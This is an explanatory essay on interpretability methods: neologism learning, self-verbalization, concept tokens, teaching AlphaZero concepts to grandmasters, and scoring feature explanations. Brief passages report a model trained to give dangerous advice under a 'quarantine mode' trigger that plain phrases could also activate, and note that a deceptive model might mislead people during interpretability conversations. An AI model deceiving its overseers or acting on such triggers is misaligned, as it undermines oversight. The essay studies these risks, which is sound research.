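Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that some concepts belong only to people and others only to machines. They expect even the concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection. Their example of a machine concept comes from AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised top players, and it went on to win the game. AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern in the position that people had no concept for. On this view, understanding an AI system is a communication problem, and solving it requires a larger vocabulary.

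One argument for coining words is that thinking in terms of words helps researchers choose how much detail to include. Words that survive in a language are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while a word like "thing" applies so widely that it conveys little. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a list of its outputs is too coarse.

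A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would mark the name as a machine's version of sentiment, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out. A new word can also be combined with other words, so someone who has a word for what a model considers a good answer can ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

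### Objections

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, arguing that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap. They also doubt that a complete map of a model's features and circuits would explain everything, because biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand it. Finally, they argue that some abstraction is unavoidable even for those who want an exact mechanical account, since nobody would analyze a computer atom by atom.

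The most important objection to coining words for unlabeled features is that a longer description in existing words can always replace a missing word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, but they object that such descriptions can be long and hard to combine with other words. For example, it would be cumbersome to define a house every time you mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, because a name for a feature that takes a page to describe saves space without adding information.

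*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people could learn with effort from "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. It conjectures, without argument, that most of a model's concepts are understandable. A new word would let people refer to an alien concept without helping them understand it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also separate referring from understanding, and they think a new word succeeds only if the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows. For example, grandmasters have learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that a beginner could not.

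*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that new terminology is useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved, and that researchers should examine how different users understand it. In an audit report, a clumsy phrase would be better than a coined word that each reader understood differently.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also proposed a way to teach a word to a language model, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed further. Neologism learning has five steps:

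1. Freeze all the model's existing weights.
2. Add one token to the vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Start the new token with the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept, such as "single".
3. Collect questions and add a request containing the new token, such as "Give me a ___ answer", where the token fills the blank.
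4. For each question, collect a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that doesn't. The rejected response is usually the model's normal answer.
5. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the chosen responses more likely.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before on any prompt that doesn't contain the new word.

Step 5 needs a quantity to minimize. Let g be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response:

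g = log p_after(response | prompt) − log p_before(response | prompt)

The loss, called APO-up, is

loss = −log σ(β(g_chosen − g_rejected)) − log σ(β g_chosen)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in probability. The first term falls when the model comes to favor the chosen response over the rejected one. The second falls when the chosen response itself becomes more likely.

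The second term discourages solutions that make both responses less likely. With β = 0.2, the value that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) used in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, the loss before training is 1.39, because both values of g are 0. If g rises to 5 for the chosen response and falls to −5 for the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.44. If g instead falls to −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, the difference is still 10, so the first term is just as small, but the second term brings the loss to 1.44, which is higher than before training.

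Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, a separate word for each of seven concepts. They used 2,100 training examples per word and tested on 100 new questions. They scored each word by the share of the gap it closed between Gemma's normal behavior and the training responses:

gap closed = (score with the new word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

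Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words, and the training responses for "short" averaged 90. The trained word closed 105 percent of this gap, so its answers were slightly shorter on average than the training responses. Across the seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between normal answers and training responses. Words trained with a simpler loss that only made the chosen responses more likely closed 70 percent.

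The words worked less well outside the sentence used in training. For five of the concepts, the average fell from 101 percent with the original request to 75 percent with differently worded requests and 52 percent when a request combined two new words. Training with 16 phrasings, including negated ones such as "not ___", and for about ten times as many steps raised the 75 percent to 96 and the 52 percent to 76. Park and colleagues also had trouble combining words on another small model, Mistral 7B. A word for child-friendly answers closed 69 percent of the gap when used alone but 23 percent when used with a word for short answers.

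In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate token solely to join two others. They trained it on pairs of behaviors, such as answering in Spanish and staying under a word limit, while keeping the tokens for the behaviors fixed. The joining token also worked for behaviors that weren't in its training and for three behaviors at once.

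A trained word has little advantage when a good English instruction exists. In Park and colleagues' test, the word for short answers closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and an English instruction closed 94.8 percent. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 86 percent and the word 69 percent. A more capable model may not need a trained word. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemma closed 46 percent of the gap on average, but the stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96 percent.

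### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to explain each new word, because a word that changes a model's behavior doesn't by itself help a person understand the concept. They call this method self-verbalization. They asked for synonyms and gave Gemma a survey of twelve questions, such as what responses of this kind are like. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the survey answers into one long description. Gemma had no training in describing the new words, unlike an activation verbalizer, which needs training to produce descriptions.

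Plug-in evaluation tests a description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring how much of the gap the description closes.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
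| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The idea came by accident from an early experiment that trained a new word on single-sentence answers. When prompted for synonyms, Gemma output "lack" and described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The synonym did shorten Gemma's answers, although it had first looked like a failure. Adding "Give me a lack answer" after questions cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65 percent of the gap to the one-sentence target. With this prompt, Gemma's tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." On Gemini-2.5-Flash, "lack" cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

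Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that people would not expect from their meaning. A synonym that seems reasonable to people can also fail on the model. Gemma's first synonym for the long-answer word was "detailed", but asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description works on a model, not whether a person would understand it.

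The synonyms may also reflect the embedding's starting point more than the concept. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The embedding for wrong answers started from the same word, and its synonyms included "small", "tiny" and "little". A researcher could train the new word several times from unrelated starting words and keep only the descriptions that recur.

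The long descriptions may not come entirely from Gemma's own account of a word. Every survey question asked for an answer of the trained kind, so the replies could display the behavior as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini's description may partly reflect how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies.

An inaccurate description can also score highly. The training responses for the wrong-answer concept came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The long description included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It closed 127 percent of the gap because the judge scored only how wrong the answers were, and gibberish is very wrong. Someone who read the description would expect nonsense and might not recognize a fluent, plausible falsehood as an example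 of the concept. A better test would compare several properties of the responses, including ones the description doesn't mention.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, acknowledges that nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds. It suggests that models may be worse at describing concepts that depend less on particular words. Many unlabeled features may be of this kind.

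### A concept without an everyday word

All seven concepts already had English descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues produced the training responses by giving a stronger model instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." The results therefore show that a model can learn a new word for a familiar concept, which is easier than learning one for a concept nobody can describe.

The closest they came to a concept without an everyday word was "likely". A response counts as likely if Gemini gives it an average log probability per byte at least 0.03 higher than that of a reference response. Few people could tell which of two responses is likelier by reading them. They trained words for "likely", "short" and "numerical" (containing more digits) together, and compared them with prompts containing five examples. The table gives the share of responses that met the request. For combined requests, it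 gives the harmonic mean of the shares for each concept, which is low if any of them is low.

| Request | Five examples | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The new words did much better for "likely" alone and somewhat better for two of its combinations. But much of the result for "likely" may come from giving short answers. When Hewitt and colleagues used only the word for "short", 72 percent of the responses were also likely, a higher share than with the word for "likely" itself.

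Hewitt and colleagues argue that the model did more than give short responses, because only 4 percent were short when they asked for numerical and likely ones. That is fair, but only 24 percent of those responses were likely. With the word for "numerical" alone, 10 percent were likely, so adding the word for "likely" seems to have had some effect besides brevity, though much less than the 0.67 suggests. The experiment is encouraging but not strong evidence that a model can learn a word for a concept that people lack.

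### Words learned from definitions

Neologism learning needs examples of the behavior, whereas *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trains a new embedding on written definitions. Sastre and Rosá take passages that define a concept, replace its name with the new token, and adjust the embedding so that a frozen model predicts the passages as well as possible. An embedding trained on a single passage can memorize the text, but several different definitions push it toward what they have in common.

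One of their tests used recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. They told Llama 3.1 8B to use the technique named by the new token when responding to mistakes by Uruguayan children learning English. The model recast 62 percent of the faulty sentences. When they used the ordinary word "recasting" instead, it recast only 17 percent and usually corrected the mistake explicitly. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the figure to 94 percent, but the model also "corrected" 90 percent of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54 percent when it was given the token.

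The advantage over English disappeared for a token meaning "hallucinations", or confident false answers. Using the token to tell the model not to hallucinate reduced false answers from 29 to 22 percent of questions, but correct answers also fell, from 25 to 18 percent, because the model more often declined to answer. The English word had much the same effect.

Sastre and Rosá also trained a token on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", a fictional landmark in Montevideo. The model treated the token as a famous tower in that city and could joke about it, but it often invented the tower's height, dates and other details. A token seems to convey a general theme more reliably than precise facts. This is a problem for features like the Arabic-script one, because an accurate description has to include the exceptions. Concept Tokens also can't supply a missing description, because someone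 has to write the definitions first.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build a word's meaning into a model during midtraining, the stage between a model's initial training and the later training that turns it into an assistant. At this stage, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a fictional "quarantine" mode, named by a new token, in which AI systems may behave badly. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice while its instructions placed it in that mode. They hoped the model would associate the bad behavior with the token and behave well without it.

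This partly worked. Without the token in its instructions, the model gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had not read the documents. But ordinary English could also trigger the behavior. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate to 51 percent, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38 percent. A simpler method, which describes the assistant in plain English during training as one that gives harmful advice, generally worked as well or better.

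The token's meaning apparently spread to related English words, even though the researchers chose a new token partly because it had no earlier associations. In a related experiment, the model could not write the token and sometimes invented a substitute, such as "elcome mode". Anyone who coins a word for a model should therefore test how the model responds to similar words as well as to the new one.

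### Naming an internal feature

In all of these experiments, data or documents define the concept. To name a feature inside the model, a researcher first needs data that isolates that feature. For the polite-refusal feature, they could have the model answer the same questions twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified within its natural range. The answers produced with the feature amplified would be the chosen responses, and the normal answers would be the rejected ones.

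Training would then fit the new word to whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers. If amplifying the feature also made answers shorter, the word might come to mean "short". If the feature only tracks who has refused what and doesn't affect the answers, training would give the word no meaning. The researcher would need to run the model with the new word, check that the feature fires more strongly, and then ablate the feature to see whether the word loses its effect.

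If the word still works without the feature, it names the behavior rather than the feature. This could easily happen, because training searches for any embedding that produces the chosen responses. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make the new embeddings unusually long, and tried a penalty that kept their length near 1. An embedding unlike any ordinary word's might affect the model in ways that ordinary prompts do not.

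### What a person and an auditor can learn from the word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a new word as successful if it lets people and models communicate something useful. By that standard, someone can use a word well without understanding the concept. For example, a user who asks for "likely" answers may get them and still be unable to recognize one. A name alone also does little for the reader, since the evidence that nonsense labels help people learn categories is weak.

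A new word can still help people investigate a concept, because they can use it in new sentences and see how the model responds. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, the model refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it had scored lowest. The word changed the scores modestly, from an average of 3.2 out of 5 for "extremely not good" answers to 3.8 for "extremely good" ones. But asking for more or less of a concept produces new examples of it, which a researcher could add to an example set.

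An auditor who has the model and the new embedding can easily repeat these tests, since the embedding for a model like Mistral 7B is only 4,096 numbers. They can measure the word's effect on new questions and in new sentences, and compare it with the effects of random existing words and of a plain English instruction. They can also replace the word with the model's own description of it and check whether the description reproduces the word's other effects, such as changes in tone or length. If the word is supposed to name a feature, they can repeat the ablation.

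These tests use prompts that contain the new word, which ordinary users will never type. To find out when the model uses the concept without being asked, the auditor still has to measure the feature on ordinary text.

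## Teaching people a machine's concept

Researchers can try to teach people a machine's concept instead of coining a word for it. They show people cases in which the machine uses the concept, then test them on new cases.

The main attempt used chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) still found many human chess concepts in its activations, and ended with the question of whether people could learn something new from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted unnamed concepts and used puzzles to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four solved more puzzles afterwards. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement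 came from learning the concepts.

### Finding the direction behind a plan

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on the line of play it rates best. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often lies behind this choice, and that the concept is more strongly present along the chosen line than along a line the search rejected. They therefore looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

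v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line. Many directions satisfy the inequality, so the researchers took the one with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which sets most of its entries to zero. The inequality also has to hold by some margin, because an all-zero direction would otherwise qualify. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

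Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected one. At step 1, the activations are (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2) on the rejected line. At step 2, they are (4, 2) and (1, 1). The smallest direction that works is (0.5, 0), which gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5 at step 1, and 2 and 0.5 at step 2.

One pair of lines could differ in many accidental ways, so the researchers added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the other. A concept that explains such a disagreement is likely one that AlphaZero learned late.

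They searched two late layers, where activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer). Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that late layers also look less human in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in deeper layers. This drop does not prove that the deeper layers contain new concepts.

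### The teachability and novelty filters

Many of the directions would be useless to a learner, for example because they apply to only one position. Schut's team therefore tried to teach each concept to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero:

1. Collect prototypes, which are positions where the chosen line scores higher on v than a rejected line at every step.
2. Find the latest earlier version that agrees with the final AlphaZero about the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. This is the student.
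3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match the final AlphaZero's move probabilities.
4. Measure how often the two agree on the prototypes held back.

A student might improve after studying any of a stronger player's moves, so the team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This test filtered out 97.6 percent of the concepts.

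The novelty filter removes concepts that human play already covers. The researchers summarized the activations from grandmasters' games with k perpendicular directions, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and measured how well each set could reconstruct v:

novelty = (squared error with directions from human games) − (squared error with directions from AlphaZero's games)

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and k is 1. If the direction from human games is (1, 0), it leaves out the 0.8, so the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), it leaves out the 0.6, so the error is 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts passed both filters.

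A concept can pass the novelty filter even if human games account for nearly all of it, as long as AlphaZero's games account for slightly more. Passing therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent from human chess.

### The grandmasters' results

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of two tests. They first chose moves in the puzzle positions, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the tests at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

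| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan begins with a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later, White pushes a pawn to b4, directly in front of its own king, and lets Black's queen capture the pawn with check. This breaks two common principles, keeping the king safe and not giving away material, but it opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed the idea, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called the queen move useful and said White could "focus on getting the b4 [pawn] break, which is not natural".

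Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. Because Black's pawn has moved, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit many good plans, and they acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The player who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward.

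### Did they learn the concepts?

An improvement from 0 to 2 could easily be luck. If the players had learned nothing and had a 36 percent chance of solving any puzzle, which was their average over both tests, about one of the 13 concepts would still go from no correct answers to two or more.

The overall improvement is harder to explain by luck. The players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of some improvement. But the formula assumes that the 13 results are independent, and they may not be, because they come from only four people.

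Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the concepts. Before the final test, each player had studied at least 12 solutions, many of which broke the usual principles. Someone who had learned only to distrust the natural move would probably also do better on the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, along with differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking by the players. They argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. But these players had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in the first test, so they had plenty of room to improve by looking harder for such moves.

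A control group could have settled this by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test, as some of the AI students did. The AI students' results suggest that this comparison matters, because studying one concept's prototypes also improved their play in random positions.

The grandmasters can't have just memorized moves, since the final positions were new. But each of those positions was an example of a concept they had studied, so they never had to recognize when a concept doesn't apply. A better test would include near misses, where a similar plan looks attractive but fails. Contrasting similar categories often helps people learn them, but the players couldn't easily do this because they didn't know which puzzles illustrated the same concept.

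Schut's team calls the study a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger one, which seems right. The results make it plausible that experts can learn from an AI system's examples without a verbal explanation, but not that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted.

### Other things people have learned from machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,155 people and a control condition (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2025). Players made ten moves through a network of points and gained or lost points on each move. Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points. By accepting three early losses of 50 points, they could reach rewards of 400, for a maximum of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. A program discovered this strategy within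 about five minutes of training, but only one of 600 people in the human-only groups did.

In 15 other groups, programs filled three of the eight places, but only in the first generation. Each person in later generations chose a player from the previous generation, copied that player's moves and then tried to solve the same networks alone. Afterwards they solved new networks, and the next generation could learn from these solutions. In nine of the 15 groups, people used the strategy in every later generation. Practice can't explain the difference from the human-only groups, which had the same practice.

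About 30 to 50 percent of each generation in these groups mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach in writing. Some of the others may have used the strategy without being able to state it, but some had not learned it. The strategy is easy to state in one sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to describe. In pilot experiments, people found strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves too hard to learn and pass on.

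Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but ophthalmologists normally can't. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to find differences between male and female eyes, such as longer and more branched blood vessels in male eyes. They then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognize these features. The ophthalmologists started at chance level and improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

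The correct answers in that study came from the patients' records, whereas in the chess study they came from AlphaZero. So the doctors learned something true about retinas, but they may not use the same cues as the network. An auditor needs people to learn the model's own concept, including any mistakes it contains.

### The model as teacher

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask it questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, which might show them why a natural move fails.

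A language model could also explain itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over a long conversation while tracking what that person knows and finds confusing. In their hypothetical example, a talking version of AlphaZero teaches a player a concept with the coined name "super_chess_37". AlphaZero works out that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player can do alone.

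Language models can already teach familiar material well. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms. Students who had a human tutor for one topic answered the first question on the next topic correctly about 61 percent of the time. The trial found a 93.6 percent probability that students tutored by LearnLM, a language model built for teaching, did better. But people already know how to explain school subjects and can check whether the model's explanations are right.

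A model that is good at a task isn't always good at teaching it. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 118 people discussed with a language model how to solve problems, then carried out the solutions alone. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to help people more, but there were large exceptions. It is therefore better to judge a model's teaching by how well its students perform. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) does this by requiring a system's teaching to measurably improve human performance.

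Kim and colleagues think other methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, because a conversation can miss important behaviors and a deceptive model might mislead the student. They suggest talking to a model while researchers ablate or amplify parts of it, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. This would make deception harder, because the model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers observe. But even an honest model can give a consistent explanation that is wrong, so researchers would still have to compare what the model teaches about a feature with the feature's measured activations and effects.

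Conversations also differ from student to student, so the method is hard to evaluate and others have no common record to examine. Kim's team proposes that the model write a summary at the end. For an unlabeled feature, however, a summary that conveyed the concept would be the description researchers had failed to find.

### The cost of training human readers

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the chess study, reports that the work took about five hours per grandmaster. The four grandmasters therefore spent about 20 hours on 13 concepts, or about an hour and a half per concept. At that rate, one person working full time would need about a year to study the 1,371 concept vectors in the preprint, and about 26,000 years to study the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

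Most features are probably easier to learn than a plan that surprises a world champion. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, the median participant finished in under 14 minutes. Even at that speed, learning 34 million features would take one person almost 4,000 years of full-time work. People would also have to start again for each new model, and perhaps for each new dictionary.

It therefore makes sense to train people only on a few features that other evidence has marked as important. The teachability filter could reduce the effort further if a researcher first checked whether a language model can learn a feature from its example set, and improved the set if the model can't. This is only a rough screen, because people and language models may find different things difficult.

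### What a trained reader adds to an audit

An auditor can find out whether a feature fires on an existing text by running the model. A trained reader is more useful when the text doesn't exist yet. For example, the reader could read a plan to use the model in a hospital and suggest which situations there would activate the feature. The auditor could then write test cases for those situations. A reader might also notice that the activating cases have something worrying in common, which a list of activation strengths would not show.

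Other people can score the reader's judgments without understanding the feature, by recording the reader's answers on new cases, running the model and counting the errors. They can also train several readers separately. If the readers agree on cases unlike the training examples, they have probably learned the same thing, although they may all have made the same mistake.

An audit report can include the training examples, the test cases and the score, but not the reader's understanding. If the reader leaves, the auditor will have to train someone else, who may not do as well. The score also matters more than the reader's expertise, because even after training, four of the best chess players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles.

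## Testing whether someone understands a feature by asking for predictions

An auditor can score a trained reader by comparing the reader's answers on new cases with what the model does. The same test works for any kind of description, which may be a phrase, a set of examples, a coined word or a diagram of connections. An observer, either a person or a language model, studies the description and then predicts how the feature will behave on new inputs. If observers who have the description predict no better than those without it, the description has failed, however clear it seems.

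### Simulatability

This test measures what researchers call simulatability. Lipton (2016) applied the term to whole models in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In Lipton's strict sense, a person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which nobody can do for a large language model.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two easier tasks. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different output. Recent work often reverses the second task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, defines counterfactual simulation as predicting what the model does when the input changes.

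The correct answer in these tasks is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong. Someone who understands the code-error feature should therefore be able to predict its false alarms.

For a single feature, there are three things to predict:

| Target | Question for the observer | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| When the feature fires | Does this passage, or this marked token, activate it? | Detection, fuzzing |
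| How strongly it fires | What is its strength on each token? | Simulation scoring |
| What changing it does | How will the output differ if we remove or amplify it? | Predicting the effects of interventions |

### Predicting the strength on each token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, read passages that activated a neuron in the older GPT-2 XL and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's strength, from 0 to 10, on each token of ten passages. Five of these were among the neuron's strongest and five were random. The score is the correlation between true strengths a and predicted strengths p:

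r = sum of (a − average a)(p − average p) / √[sum of (a − average a)² × sum of (p − average p)²]

Suppose an observer has studied the polite-refusal feature and makes these predictions:

| | Sorry | but | I | cannot | help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted strength | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The true strengths differ from that average by 2, −2, −2, 4 and −2, and the predictions by 6, −2, −2, 0 and −2. The products of the paired differences add up to 24. The squared differences add up to 32 for the true strengths and 48 for the predictions, so r is 24 / √(32 × 48), or about 0.61.

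Correlation ignores scale, so r would still be 0.61 if the observer multiplied every prediction by ten. A researcher who cares about the actual strength should also report the average error, which is 1.6 here.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The explanation also doesn't cover a neuron's effects, such as whether one that fires on periods helps the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

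### Predicting whether the feature fires

Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute because the observer has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the observer reads a whole passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the observer judges whether they are the ones where the feature fires. They argue that an SAE feature is off almost all the time, so knowing when it fires matters more than knowing its exact strength.

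The usual score for such answers is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active items judged active + share of inactive items judged inactive)

An observer who always answers "no" gets 0 on the active items and 1 on the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. In the five-token example, the observer correctly expected the feature to fire only on "Sorry" and "cannot", so the balanced accuracy is 1. The correlation is only 0.61 because the observer was wrong about where the feature fires most strongly.

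With 100 passages per feature, detection and fuzzing each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against passages, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. They recommend using several tests, because a label that is right about the token but wrong about the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

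Poor labels can still score well. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows a feature that fires on words in phrases such as "said in a statement" and "said in an email". Its label, which began "Structural elements in discourse", scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, but few people who read it would think of press statements. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature whose label, about the verb "search", got perfect scores, although the feature does not activate on "Search" in one of its own example passages.

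The number of test items also matters. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge sees four active and four inactive passages for each of 1,000 features. That is reasonable for comparing whole dictionaries, because the scores are averaged over many features. But a judge who tossed a coin for each passage would get all eight right for about four of the 1,000 features, so a perfect score on one feature is weak evidence that the judge understands it.

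### Descriptions that are too broad

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing things each explanation covered, and separately searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated each neuron. The neurons fired in only 64 percent of the cases where the explanations predicted they would (precision), and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the actual firings (recall). For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence.

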